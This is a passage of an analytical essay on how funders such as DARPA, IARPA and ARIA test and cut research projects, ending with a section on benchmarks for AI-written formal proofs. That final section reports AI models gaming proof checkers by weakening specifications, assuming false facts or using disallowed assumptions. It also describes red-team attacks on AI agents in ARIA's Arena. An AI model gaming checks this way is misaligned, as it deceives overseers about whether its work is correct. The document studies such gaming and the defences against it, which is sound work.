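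Chetan Nayak, who leads Microsoft's quantum hardware work, answered the critics partly by citing DARPA. In a statement to Scientific American for *Top quantum computer expert claims Microsoft's 'topological qubit' doesn't hold up*, he said DARPA had advanced the company after independently evaluating its public and proprietary results.

This argument has some merit, because more than 50 experts had examined Microsoft's and PsiQuantum's approaches, with access to information Legg didn't have, and the pilot program eliminated half of its companies. But DARPA had decided only that Microsoft's design was worth testing further. Ivezic compares this to being admitted to an exam, and DARPA's own description supports the comparison. Micah Stoutimore, by then QBI's managing director, said that Stage C is where "we begin moving from plans to proof."

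A funder can reasonably move a claim to the next stage of testing even if it thinks the claim is probably false. Suppose DARPA gave Microsoft's design a 10 percent chance of working, and early warning of a working machine would be worth $10 billion to the United States. The expected value of finding out would be $1 billion, which would easily justify a $300 million test. So DARPA could have promoted Microsoft while being fairly sure that Legg is right.

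Legg's critique is also much easier to check. Legg used public data and published the code, so other physicists can repeat the analysis. Under DARPA's agreements, only DARPA and its evaluation team can see the data that companies provide for evaluation, unless the company gives written permission to release it. DARPA shares its conclusions with other parts of the US government. ChannelNews' *Questions Raised Over Microsoft Quantum Computing Claims* reports that Microsoft shares data with DARPA but considers some of it commercially sensitive.

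If DARPA's team eventually finds that Microsoft's wires have no gap, the public may learn only that the company's name has disappeared from a web page, which also happens between contracts. Before Stage C, DARPA could agree with each company on a short list of claims to test, such as the presence of a gap, and on publishing which ones passed. This would inform the public without revealing how anyone makes a chip.

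The same problem affects DARPA's view of the whole field. By March 2026, when DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative expands quest to separate hype from reality* (2026) invited new companies to apply, the agency had moved from skepticism to thinking somebody would probably succeed by 2033. When a skeptical, well-informed team changes its mind, that is meaningful evidence. But outsiders can't see what changed it, so they have to decide how much to trust the team.

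### A forecasting tournament with one survivor

Cutting a team is much easier to justify when every team takes the same test. IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, ran a forecasting tournament called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) from 2011 to 2015. Five university-led teams estimated the probabilities of the same world events, such as a country leaving the eurozone by a certain date. A control group answered the questions too.

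IARPA used the Brier score. In the simplest form of the score, a team that assigns probability *p* to an event scores (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A team that always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

The score rewards honesty. If a team believes that the probability is *q* but reports *p*, its expected score is

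*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The team can't change the last term, so it does best by making *p* equal to *q*.

*Superforecasting* (2015), by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, gives the results for the Good Judgment Project, a team Tetlock helped lead. The team beat the control group by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second. A 60 percent improvement would, for example, lower a score of 0.25 to 0.10. The team also beat its university competitors by 30 to 70 percent. According to Tetlock and Gardner, IARPA dropped the other teams after two years because the Good Judgment Project was doing so much better.

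This is the winner's account, but every team faced the same questions and real events determined the answers, so the margins are more trustworthy than most self-reported results. They are also large enough that luck is unlikely to explain them. They don't show whether the winners had better forecasters or better ways of combining forecasts, the same kind of problem that STAC had with tools and analysts. The Good Judgment Project investigated this by randomly assigning its forecasters to different conditions, such as receiving training or working in groups, so IARPA could keep comparing several methods even after it had only one team.

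However, cutting teams by rank can weaken their incentive to forecast honestly. Suppose two teams both believe an event has a 70 percent chance of happening. If one reports 70 percent and the other 71, the second scores better whenever the event happens, which is 70 percent of the time. A team that cares only about finishing first therefore gains by exaggerating slightly. This matters less over hundreds of questions, but a team far behind near the deadline has little to lose by making extreme forecasts. A funder can reduce the problem by continuing every team that beats the control group by a set margin.

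### What happened to struggling energy projects

ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's version of DARPA, funds many different technologies and can't give them all the same test. Its program directors agree on milestones with each project team, review progress every quarter, and can recommend ending a project early.

Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney studied this process in *Know When to Fold 'Em* (2020). They used the agency's internal records to track how its staff managed projects after funding them, including changes to milestones, budgets and schedules. Projects that made poor progress were more likely to end early.

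This suggests that ARPA-E didn't end projects at random, but it doesn't establish that the agency ended the right ones. The directors who judge a project's progress also recommend whether to continue it, so a director who has lost faith in a project may rate it more harshly. The records also can't show what a terminated project would have achieved with the rest of its money. Goldstein and Kearney call their study an empirical description of how the agency manages risk, and such records can't support much more than that.

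An agency could learn more about how often its cuts are mistakes by continuing a random sample of the projects it had planned to end. If it continued 20 and four succeeded, it could estimate that about a fifth of its cuts were mistakes, though the small sample would make this estimate very uncertain. Most of the money would go to projects that failed, which would be hard to explain to Congress. Atom Computing's return was an accidental experiment of this kind, but one company isn't enough to estimate an error rate.

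### What a cut saves and what it loses

The clearest benefit of cutting teams is that a funder can afford to try more of them. If DARPA had promised each of the 18 companies it chose in 2025 the maximum payment for all three stages, it could have owed about $5.7 billion. Paying for 18 companies in Stage A, 11 in Stage B and four in Stage C costs at most about $1.4 billion. Because the first stage is so cheap, DARPA can look at unlikely ideas that it would not fund if it had to commit $300 million at the start.

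Cutting too many teams is risky when nobody knows which approach will work. DARPA considers it more likely than not that at least one company will succeed by 2033, partly because different technologies face different obstacles. That can be true even if each company will probably fail. If each of the 15 companies on DARPA's list in October 2026 had an independent 5 percent chance, the probability of at least one success would be 54 percent. If DARPA kept only the three best, the probability would fall to 27 percent, even if they had a 10 percent chance each.

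The companies' chances of success aren't fully independent, so this calculation overstates the value of variety. For example, Microsoft will supply Atom Computing with error-correction codes as part of the program, and a flaw in those codes could hurt both companies. A funder that wants to preserve variety should count different approaches rather than teams.

Teams that might be cut may also propose safer work. William Wulf made this complaint about DARPA's reviews in 2005, and QBI's 2033 deadline could have a similar effect, since a company whose idea needs ten more years of basic physics couldn't plausibly meet it. But the first companies to reach Stage C had two of the riskiest designs in the field. The pilot program had asked for underexplored approaches, and its evaluators judged whether a design could eventually lead to a useful computer rather than how many qubits the company already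 had. The funder's criteria seem to affect how much risk teams take at least as much as the threat of being cut does.

A more serious concern is that companies may hide failures. Unlike a HACMS builder, a QBI company that admits a weakness may lose a contract worth up to $300 million. It may also lose standing with investors, since Ivezic reports that PsiQuantum cites its Stage C status in investor materials. DARPA's secrecy probably helps, because a company can show the evaluation team a problem without showing it to competitors, but secrecy doesn't reduce the fear of being cut.

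In Stages A and B, the evaluation team depends heavily on designs, plans and data from the companies. It can ask hard questions and grade missing evidence harshly, but a company that knows about a fatal flaw may be able to keep quiet about it. In Stage C, the government tests components and prototypes directly, so the team can find a problem even if the company never mentions it.

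## ARIA's Safeguarded AI: from self-proposed milestones to a central red team

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried several of these arrangements within a single program, Safeguarded AI, which has £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. Its first director was David Dalrymple, lead author of the paper that gave provable AI the terms "world model", "safety specification" and "verifier". At first, ARIA let teams propose many of their own milestones. It then cancelled two large parts of the program before they began, and in 2026 advertised for a central red team to attack the work of a new group of builders.

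### The gatekeeper

The program's original aim was an AI "gatekeeper" that would monitor other AI agents and keep their behavior safe. According to ARIA's 2024 call for pilot projects, *Safeguarded AI*, a gatekeeper would combine a world model and safety specifications for one field with machine-learning components that propose actions and generate guarantees. In the updated plan published in May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple's successor, Nora Ammann, writes that a specification could, for example, set an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing.

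For instance, an AI might propose a new schedule for the power stations on an electricity grid. The gatekeeper would accept the schedule only if it came with a checkable certificate showing that, according to the world model, it raises the chance of a blackout that day by no more than one in a million.

ARIA planned to build the mathematical tools in TA1, the machine learning in TA2 and the applications in TA3. It wanted to use the applications to challenge the claim that guaranteed safe AI has no economic value beyond that of ordinary AI. It offered £5.4 million for about 10 pilots and planned to follow them with two to four larger projects sharing more than £8 million. ARIA looked for fields that already had some method of prediction or control, and invited the organizations that run systems in those fields to supply data on current performance, which would have given the program a baseline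 before anyone built anything.

The pilot teams would also write test problems, from simple to complex, as benchmarks for the whole program. But ARIA promised to tailor the program's AI systems to "these particular problems," so a good score would have been weak evidence that the systems could solve others. NIST avoided this in its speech tests by using new recordings it had held back.

### Milestones that teams helped to write

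In February 2025, ARIA offered £14.2 million to between three and six teams that would turn the program's mathematics into usable software. Under its call, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), infrastructure teams would spend 27 months on software for storing and checking world models, specifications and proofs, and interface teams would spend 30 months on ways for people to write and review them.

Both groups faced a go/no-go decision after 12 months. ARIA would judge the infrastructure teams on how thoroughly they had worked out what the software needed to do, and the interface teams on whether they could identify, design and test a small set of interfaces. Successful teams would continue, perhaps on a larger scale. ARIA would redirect projects where necessary and close any that had no viable way forward.

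This is closer to Anthony Tether's rule than anything in HACMS or PROVERS, because ARIA fixed in advance the date, what would be tested and the possible consequence. But it set no passing score and allowed redirection as a third option, so it could justify continuing almost any project. Applicants also drafted their own quarterly milestones, which ARIA then revised with them.

A requirements document is still worth examining at 12 months, since a team that builds the wrong software wastes the remaining 15. ARIA had also arranged for an outsider to check it. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the call for a large machine-learning award, the winner would sign off the requirements in May 2026. As a future user of the software, the winner would have had good reason to reject a poor document. ARIA then cancelled the award, which left nobody in that role.

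The projects were due to start in June 2025, so the decision was due around June 2026. Any announcement of the result is hard to find. Ammann wrote in May 2026, just before the decision was due, that the tooling area was fully funded, but that doesn't show that every team passed. ARIA's *Funded projects* marks at least seven of the program's theory projects as "Closed" without giving a reason. Some or all of them may have finished on schedule.

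The machine-learning award would have given a single nonprofit £18 million. Applicants had to propose numerical measures for four technical objectives, establish a baseline for each with off-the-shelf tools, and predict how the measures would change over two years. They would also draft the milestones, which ARIA would finalize with the winner at the start of the project.

Researchers often know best what is worth measuring in a new field, but an applicant who chooses both the measure and the baseline can choose a weak baseline. A builder in ANSR could have done the same if there had been no evaluation team. Competition for the award would have encouraged ambitious promises, but ARIA planned to finalize the milestones after choosing the winner, who would no longer have been competing.

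ARIA usefully asked applicants to predict their results while accounting for general improvements in AI. Suppose off-the-shelf models solve 20 percent of a set of problems at the start of 2026, and the funded team's system solves 70 percent at the end of 2027. If the off-the-shelf models of late 2027 solve 60 percent, the team's work has added 10 percentage points, not 50. Applicants could only guess at the 60 percent figure, so an evaluator would have had to measure it at the end.

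### Two cancellations and no missed milestone

Applications for the award closed in October 2025. Late that year, before any team had started the work, ARIA announced that it would no longer pursue the machine-learning area in its planned form. According to the program's overview page, *Safeguarded AI*, frontier AI was improving so quickly that ARIA expected to achieve more by expanding the tools than by funding specialized AI systems to use them. Ammann reports that ARIA moved the £18 million to tooling.

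ARIA later dropped the second phase of applications as well. ARIA had wanted this phase to show that people could get value from AI through a gatekeeper, with far less risk than through a general-purpose chat service. The plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA concluded that this had proved wrong. Ammann adds that an early international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely.

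These are good reasons to change a plan, and giving up a goal when one of its main assumptions fails is close to what Tether wanted from go/no-go reviews. But ARIA was making a judgment about the rest of the AI industry, so its decision isn't evidence about whether a gatekeeper would have worked or whether any team was doing badly.

The cancellation also left the question about economic value mostly unanswered. ARIA let the pilots run to their scheduled end and considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress. In one of them, the startup HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work. This was useful preparation, but the teams would have had to show in the second phase that a safeguarded AI could outperform existing methods.

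### From gatekeepers to secure software

In 2024, ARIA chose not to focus on verified software because it thought AI researchers already considered such work possible and valuable, although it also thought the field was highly suitable for a simplified gatekeeper. Two years later, ARIA made secure software the program's main application because AI models had begun to find serious flaws in widely used software.

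This kind of guarantee is easier because a software specification can state which outputs are acceptable for each input without a model of patients or power stations. If the new projects succeed, they will show that AI can help prove software secure, but they will provide much less evidence about whether anyone can build a world model accurate enough for the original guarantee. Some of the tooling teams are still working on that problem.

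On May 20, 2026, ARIA published its new plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for three to six blue teams and one red team. Each blue team gets about £2.5 million to £3.5 million to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and must use AI to attempt proofs that would otherwise be impractical. The red team gets £2 million to £3 million to attack everything the blue teams build.

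One of ARIA's sample targets is SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in to remote servers. The attacker can send the server any message but has no valid login. The blue team would prove that the server either handles each message as the published standard requires or rejects it, that no malformed message can corrupt memory, and that nobody gets a session without completing a valid login. The proof would assume that the encryption and the operating system are correct.

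A red team would gain little from sending this server malformed messages, but it could look for gaps in the specification, faults in the parts that the proof assumes are correct, and mistakes in how the server connects to other software. ARIA asks red-team applicants to explain how they would find these problems.

The red and blue teams could still argue over which attacks are in scope. ARIA limits its claims for formal methods to "pure cyber" attacks, which exploit the behavior of code, and estimates that these account for 30 to 40 percent of the total cost. It excludes attacks that rely on tricking people, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers or physical side channels. Yet it tells red-team applicants that deployment failures are critical. If the red team gets into a perfectly verified server through a bad default setting, the blue team may say the attack doesn't count. ARIA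 should settle such questions before the first attack, because the HACMS accounts disagree partly over what was in scope.

Two other sample targets deal with AI directly. In the first, every model output must pass a series of checks before it reaches a user or a tool. The blue team would prove that no output can bypass the checks, but not that the checks are effective. If the checks miss 5 percent of harmful outputs, those will still get through, even if the proof is sound. In the second, the blue team would assume that an attacker can take over an AI agent, and prove that the agent still can't use files or tools without permission. Both targets are much more modest than the gatekeeper of 2024, but a red team could start testing them within weeks.

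### Six weeks of building and one of attack

The teams work in eight-week cycles. For six weeks, each blue team builds a system and proves that it meets a declared specification under a declared threat model. The red team then attacks for a week and reports what it tried, what happened and how to reproduce any successful attack. In the last week, the blue teams study the reports and agree with ARIA on new targets. At most eight cycles fit between September 2026 and the end of November 2027.

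An organization may apply for both roles but can't hold both. This rules out the arrangement in HACCS, where one contractor would have evaluated a system it had helped assemble. However, the call doesn't mention subcontractors, whom DARPA's rule for AI Quantified explicitly covered, or other business between the red team and the companies it tests.

ARIA gives the blue teams research funding but hires the red team under a commercial service contract, with deliverables, acceptance criteria and payments tied to the cycles. This contract suits work that repeats every eight weeks, and the blue teams don't control the red team's pay. But ARIA, which wants the program to succeed, decides whether each red team report is acceptable.

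ARIA seems aware of the risk. It asks for "evaluative independence" and intellectual honesty, and doesn't want a red team that sees itself mainly as an adviser. The HACMS red team, which attended design meetings, was closer to an adviser. But ARIA will also favor applicants who are motivated to make AI-enabled formal methods work. That seems an odd selection criterion, though a tester who hopes a method will succeed can still test it honestly.

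The red team can see all of the blue teams' work during the six weeks of building. It will need this access because it has only one week to attack. The HACMS red team had six weeks for each assessment, and DARPA planned two to four weeks in PROVERS. ARIA expects its red team to handle three to five blue teams at once, so a team of 10 facing five systems would have two person-weeks for each. The testers can prepare attacks in advance, and AI tools probably let them do more in a week than the HACMS team could in 2013, but they will have little time to follow up anything unexpected.

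The red team can also see how a specification changes. Suppose an AI agent fails to prove a property in week 4 and succeeds in week 5 after dropping a requirement. The finished specification and proof will match, and someone who sees only those may never learn that the requirement existed. But, as in HACMS, the testers may come to share the builders' assumptions. ARIA could reduce this risk by keeping a few red team members away from the work until it is finished.

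The schedule includes no time to repair what the red team breaks, and ARIA doesn't require a second attack on a repaired system. A blue team could propose the repaired version as its next target, but that would leave less time for something more ambitious. In HACMS, the red team returned to the same vehicles in each phase, so it could check whether the builders had closed the routes it had used before.

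### What ARIA will judge

ARIA lists nine criteria for judging a blue team's project. They include the precision and completeness of the specification, the realism of the threat model, the clarity of the remaining assumptions, and how well the system withstands the red team. ARIA will also consider whether AI made more work possible and whether anyone is likely to use the result.

These criteria are much harder to satisfy with a trivial proof than HACCS's target for the share of code verified. ARIA also plans to consult infrastructure operators about specifications and threat models. An operator might notice that a specification permits something dangerous, as the HACMS geofence specification did, before a team spends six weeks proving that its software meets the specification.

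The call contains no numerical threshold for any of the nine criteria, no explanation of how ARIA will weigh them, and no rule for ending a blue team's contract. A team could lose to the red team in every cycle and continue because its targets were ambitious, and keeping it might be the right decision. ARIA's funding terms are in a separate document and may cover early termination, but a general power to end contracts would not be a go/no-go milestone. The review planned after the first three cycles would be a natural place for such a milestone.

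The call doesn't provide for a control team either, although ARIA wants to test whether AI-enabled formal methods can make strong cyber defense practical at scale. So, as in HACMS, nobody could separate the effect of the proofs from the effect of careful engineering. A control team could build the same component with the same AI models and budget, including up to £200,000 of computing per cycle, but use ordinary testing instead of proofs. The red team would then attack both versions, ideally without knowing which was which.

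ARIA may not need a control team to show that AI has made proofs faster, because verification was so slow before. By ARIA's estimate, verifying the seL4 kernel took about 27 person-years. The figure of 11 person-years given earlier probably counts less of the work. A four-person blue team has 24 person-weeks to build and verify a system in one cycle. If it verified a comparable kernel in that time, it would be nearly 60 times as fast by ARIA's figure and about 24 times as fast by the lower one. Either result would be remarkable, although seL4's proofs are public and an AI might have learned from them. The choice of baseline would matter more if the gain were much smaller, since a team that was only twice as fast by ARIA's figure would be slower than seL4's developers by the lower one.

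### What outsiders will see

Blue teams must publish all their specifications and proofs, because ARIA believes trust depends on outsiders being able to inspect them. This is a big improvement on HACCS, where outsiders can't find out what any team proved.

The rule doesn't cover the software itself, which the teams own. If a team takes no steps toward commercial use or deployment within 12 months of the project's end, ARIA may require it to release the software or may transfer the commercial rights. Until then, a team could apparently keep its code private. A proof about a program normally refers to its code, so an outsider might be able to read the specification but not run the proof checker on the real software.

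A more serious omission is that the call doesn't require anyone to publish the red-team reports, even though ARIA wants them to be clear enough to serve as "a credible external record." Readers could see all the proofs without learning about the attacks that succeeded. ARIA could avoid this by publishing each report once the blue team has had time to repair the flaws.

ARIA cites HACMS as proof that formally verified systems can withstand intense attack, and refers readers to the article by Fisher and colleagues and to DARPA's case study. Its references omit the red team's final report, which lists the remaining failures. Kathleen Fisher, who launched HACMS and co-wrote that article, is now ARIA's chief executive.

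Still, ARIA gives good reasons for hiring a red team. It warns that a specification may be incomplete, that a threat model may omit real attacks, and that trusted components may fail. The HACMS red team found problems of the first two kinds. Fisher's experience may have influenced the call, but this resemblance doesn't show that it did, because ARIA leaves the choice of projects largely to its program directors.

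### A new target every eight weeks

ARIA changes the targets because it expects AI to keep improving. A proof that seems ambitious in September 2026 may be routine by the following summer, and a team with a fixed 15-month plan couldn't raise its targets to match. ARIA has to approve every target, so a blue team can't simply choose an easy one.

The drawback is that progress becomes hard to measure. In this hypothetical example, a blue team works up to a complete SSH server.

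| Cycle | Target | Lines of code | Serious flaws found in one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Message reader | 2,000 | 1 |
| 4 | Login system | 8,000 | 3 |
| 7 | Complete server | 30,000 | 4 |

The drop from 0.5 to 0.13 flaws per thousand lines may not reflect real progress, because the red team may have missed a larger share of the server's flaws. The server is 15 times as large as the message reader, and the red team had only a week to examine each. Comparing blue teams is harder still, because each builds different software and may use different proof tools. STAC's scores were also hard to compare from one engagement to the next, but all of its teams answered the same questions.

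Changing targets also reduces the scrutiny each system gets. If a blue team moves to an unrelated target, the red team gets no second chance to find a flaw it missed. But ARIA encourages teams to choose targets that build on earlier ones, so the red team will probably see some of the code more than once.

ARIA could keep the flexible targets and still get a usable comparison. In the last cycle, the red team could attack all the earlier systems again with the best tools then available, which would show how much it had missed. ARIA could also keep one small target secret and give it to a blue team near the start and to a similar team near the end. Comparing two teams would be imprecise, but the second team wouldn't benefit from having solved the problem before.

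### Waiting for the first teams

ARIA planned to notify applicants by July 31, 2026, and to start the first cycle on September 1. In early December, the program's funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, still stated that ARIA would announce the successful teams "in the coming months." ARIA was also accepting more proposals from blue teams, which it reviews quarterly. If the first teams started on time, the red team made its first attacks in mid-October. Neither the teams' names nor any results appear to be public.

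### The Arena

ARIA has planned a much more open test in another program, Scaling Trust, which has £49.8 million to develop ways for AI agents to deal securely with agents they can't trust. ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026) sought a partner to build and run the Arena, a public competition with a budget of about £10 million over three years.

Anyone in the world can enter an Arena challenge, in which each agent receives a task and a security policy, such as a rule against revealing certain data. The agents interact, and each is scored separately on completing its task and keeping to its policy. An agent that refused to communicate would have perfect security but no utility, so it couldn't win the way the useless painkiller pump could. Red teams also take part, only to make other agents break their policies.

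| | Safeguarded AI's cybersecurity projects | Scaling Trust's Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | One red team under contract | Anyone, plus ARIA's own red team |
| Baseline | None in the call | ARIA's own agent |
| Targets | Different for each team, new every eight weeks | Shared challenges, which may change every quarter |
| Required publication | Specifications and proofs | All results, with transcripts at some point |
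| Money | Research funding | Prizes of about £250,000 a quarter and £1 million a season |

The baseline agent could solve the problem of changing targets. Suppose a team scores 60 in one quarter and 50 on harder challenges in the next, while ARIA's agent drops from 40 to 20. The team's lead has grown from 20 points to 30, even though its own score fell. The comparison works only if ARIA keeps the agent unchanged, or at least keeps an old copy to run alongside the new one.

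An open competition also brings in attackers with a wider range of habits and blind spots than a single red team has. But prizes can distort what they do. A competitor who discovers a powerful attack early might save it for the £1 million season prize, and until then the agents would look safer than they are. ARIA also expects some entrants to use fake identities to manipulate the leaderboard. And most entrants won't spend weeks studying one team's proofs, as the Safeguarded AI red team can.

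ARIA's request for proposals gave October 2026 as the Arena's launch date, while *Scaling Trust*, the program's funding page, gave the third quarter. In October, ARIA's *Funded projects* still described the competition in the future tense. ARIA's November overview, also titled *Scaling Trust*, describes the Arena but gives no results, and ARIA doesn't appear to have published any scores since.

Once the Arena is running, ARIA could also use it to test some of Safeguarded AI's software. The system that limits what a hijacked AI agent can do would be a good candidate. People who had not watched it being built could attack it, and ARIA could enter the same agent without the verified software to see how much difference the proof made.

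## Vericoding: what scores for AI-written proofs leave unchecked

ARIA's Safeguarded AI program now depends partly on how good AI is at writing proofs. Researchers measure this with *vericoding* tasks, in which an AI model receives a formal specification and must write a program and a machine-checked proof that the program meets the specification.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) released 12,504 of these specifications, by far the largest set at the time. It reported that AI models solved 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean. Dafny is a programming language whose verifier fills in much of the proof automatically, and Verus does something similar for Rust programs. In Lean, the author usually has to spell out more of the proof.

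### Making and scoring the tasks

Bursuc and colleagues collected verified programs, ordinary programming exercises and the documentation of a mathematics library. They deleted any existing programs and proofs and left gaps for the AI to fill. Where a source had only an English description, an AI model wrote the formal specification. AI models also translated many specifications between languages, and a model compared each translation with the original.

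After checks for errors, 10,868 tasks remained. Bursuc and colleagues scored 4,006 of the Lean tasks separately because those tasks had weaker specifications that allowed more trivial solutions, so the 27 percent covers only 2,361 tasks.

A model had five attempts at each task, or ten for a difficult set on arithmetic with very large numbers. After each failure, it received the checker's error messages. An attempt passed if the checker accepted it and a script found no known trick for bypassing the checker.

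The headline percentages count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. The best single model solved 67.5 percent of the Dafny tasks, 30.9 percent of the Verus tasks and 17.9 percent of the Lean tasks. Bursuc and colleagues also report that success on an older Dafny benchmark rose from 68 to 96 percent in about a year, but this overstates the gain because the first figure is for one model and the second counts tasks solved by any of the nine. The best single model reached 89 percent, which is still a large improvement.

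Differences in scores between languages are also hard to interpret. Verus makes programmers guard against numbers too large for the machine to store, the fault that let the painkiller pump deliver 240 milligrams, while Dafny's ordinary integers have no upper limit. To address this kind of problem, *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets identical requirements for 77 classical algorithms in all three languages.

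Bursuc and colleagues looked for faulty specifications by reading five randomly chosen successful solutions for each language and source. About 9 percent of the specifications were too weak, and another 15 percent were poor translations. They read at most about 125 solutions and gave small sources as much weight as large ones, so the combined 24 percent is a rough estimate for the whole benchmark. As they point out, a task with a faulty specification is still a valid test of proof writing, but solving it doesn't show that the AI wrote the program somebody wanted.

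### Scores in 2026

In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) tested newer models on 423 of the Lean tasks. Yao excluded sources whose specifications AI had written from English and sources that came partly from code scraped from the web.

| Model and setup, same 423 tasks | Solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, original 2025 test | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.4, similar setup, reasoning switched off | 24.6% |
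| GPT-5.4 with reasoning, library search and up to 10 calls to the model | 60.3% |
| The same with up to 50 calls | 95.0% |

Most of the gain appeared when Yao gave the model time to reason, a search tool and more attempts. An older model might have made less use of these, so running GPT-5 in the new setup would have shown how much the model itself had improved. Yao's supervisor, Max Tegmark, co-wrote the benchmark, so the score comes from people close to the test rather than from OpenAI, which made the model. But the tasks had been public since 2025, and nobody held back a fresh set for testing the way NIST did for speech recognition.

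Larger programs are harder to verify. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 43 software repositories with 2,705 specifications in Lean, and tested AI agents on it themselves. Given 90 minutes per repository, the best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87 percent of the specifications but finished only 27 of the 43 repositories. The unproved specifications matter for the same reason as the unverified 5 percent in HACCS. For example, in a program that checks digital certificates, the best agent proved 112 of 119 specifications. No agent proved any of the other seven, four of which deal with the website names a certificate covers.

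Stronger models have come out since that test in August. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that its agent solved all 100 tasks in another benchmark, a set of Lean proofs about software. The result is self-reported, but anyone with the proofs can recheck them.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. The proof is very short, and any sound checker will accept it.

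An evaluator can detect this weakness by testing the specification on wrong outputs. For the input [3, 1, 2], the right output is [1, 2, 3], and five wrong ones are [ ], [1, 2], [3, 2, 1], [1, 2, 4] and [1, 1, 3]. The original specification rejects only [3, 2, 1], and each added requirement rules out more of them.

| Requirements on the output | Wrong outputs rejected | Wrong program that still passes |
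|---|---|---|
| In order | 1 of 5 | Return an empty list |
| Also as long as the input | 3 of 5 | Return all zeros |
| Also only values from the input | 4 of 5 | Repeat the smallest value |
| Also each value as often as in the input | 5 of 5 | None |

Experts can also mistake a weak specification for a strong one. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes an AI-written specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers labeled it "strong," but an empty list satisfies it even when the two lists share elements. An automated test with altered outputs found the error.

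The evaluator can also alter the program and rerun the proof. For *SWE-Proof* (2026), an AI agent wrote 20 candidate programs to attack the specification for one bug fix in the web framework Django. Nineteen reached the verifier and none exposed a weakness, although an earlier version of the specification had failed some of these attacks. *DafnyCert* (2026) automates a related test. It calls a specification weak if two programs can pass verification but return different outputs for the same input. Anyone can confirm the result by verifying and running both programs.

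When a specification allows different results, people still have to decide whether the difference matters. If two routes between cities are equally short, a route planner may return either, so the specification can allow both. But the difference often matters. *DafnyCert* cites earlier work that found ten specification bugs in six verified systems, each of which let an incorrect program pass.

Some "verified" programs have almost no specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reran a published method for writing Dafny programs with AI on 164 short programming problems. Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the programs, but about 95 percent of those had no postcondition, meaning no statement of what the output must satisfy. Dafny had proved basic properties, such as that the programs would finish, but had only assumed that they would give the right answers to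 a few examples. Only 1.9 percent of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a separate specification.

That 1.9 percent counts references, which are an imperfect measure of whether a specification is good. A program can have a useful postcondition without referring to anything else, and a program that passes the reference check can refer to a rule that is always true. The programs were mostly right, since about 93 percent of all attempts passed ordinary tests, but "99.1 percent verified" would give a funder very little reason to trust them.

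Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires every component to reference a specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11 and 15 percent of its fully verified programs still failed tests that the AI hadn't seen. Some of these failures may come from errors in translation or in the tests rather than in the specifications. Withheld tests are still one of the easiest checks available, and a computer can run them once somebody has written them. *AxDafny* (2026) describes a similar check, in which the researchers translate verified programs into Python and run them on the original benchmark's tests.

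### Requirements that contradict each other

When requirements on the output conflict, no program can meet them, and a capable AI gets a failing score for an impossible task. Conflicting conditions on the input instead let every program pass. For example, if a pump controller only has to be correct for requests that are both above 30 milligrams and below 10, any controller passes, because no such request exists.

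Vero's developers found two conflicting output requirements for a program that decodes Base64, a way of writing data as text. One required the program to recognize "=" as padding, and the other required it to reject a range of characters that included "=". Human reviewers had missed the conflict, but GPT-5.5 proved that no program could satisfy both requirements.

Ye and colleagues had allowed agents to submit this kind of proof instead of a solution. Before releasing the benchmark, they confirmed and repaired 38 faulty specifications in nine of the 43 repositories. Most were bad translations or lacked a necessary condition. One draft repair was wrong, and a second AI auditor rejected it.

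Computers can do much of this work. An evaluator can ask an AI to prove that a set of requirements can't all be met, and can check that the input conditions are compatible by asking for one input that meets them all. If the search finds neither a contradiction nor an example, the evaluator still doesn't know whether the specification can be met. A person also has to decide how to fix a contradiction, because removing either of the two conflicting requirements would resolve it.

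### Facts that nobody proved

Proof languages let authors declare a fact without proving it. Engineers need this for facts about hardware or outside libraries, but an AI can misuse it. If a proof assumes something false, such as 0 = 1, any conclusion follows. *TLA-Verus* (2026) notes that Verus still reports zero errors for such a proof.

The AI can also make the task easier by changing the specification. *TLA-Verus* and *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describe automatic checks for changed tasks and unproved assumptions. These checks matter especially during training, when an AI rewarded for accepted proofs could learn to weaken specifications or assume their conclusions.

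Ye and colleagues rebuild every Vero submission. They copy only the parts the agent was allowed to write into a fresh version of the repository, which restores any specification the agent changed, and then run the checker themselves. The grader also uses Lean to list every assumption behind a theorem, and compares that list with three standard assumptions and any others the benchmark's curators have approved.

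The grader rejected 368 results for disallowed assumptions. Most used a Lean command that runs a calculation as compiled code instead of having Lean's small proof checker check it. In one example, the claim was true and the command was a legitimate part of Lean, but the proof then relied on the compiler, which is much more code to trust than the proof checker.

How strictly to limit the assumptions a proof may use is partly a matter of judgment, and it changes the scores. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* reports that Claude Fable 5 had 100 successes out of 100 under the benchmark's own rules, but 89 when proofs that use disallowed assumptions are excluded. Software can list the assumptions each proof uses, but someone has to decide in advance which ones are acceptable.

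### Faults in the checker and around it

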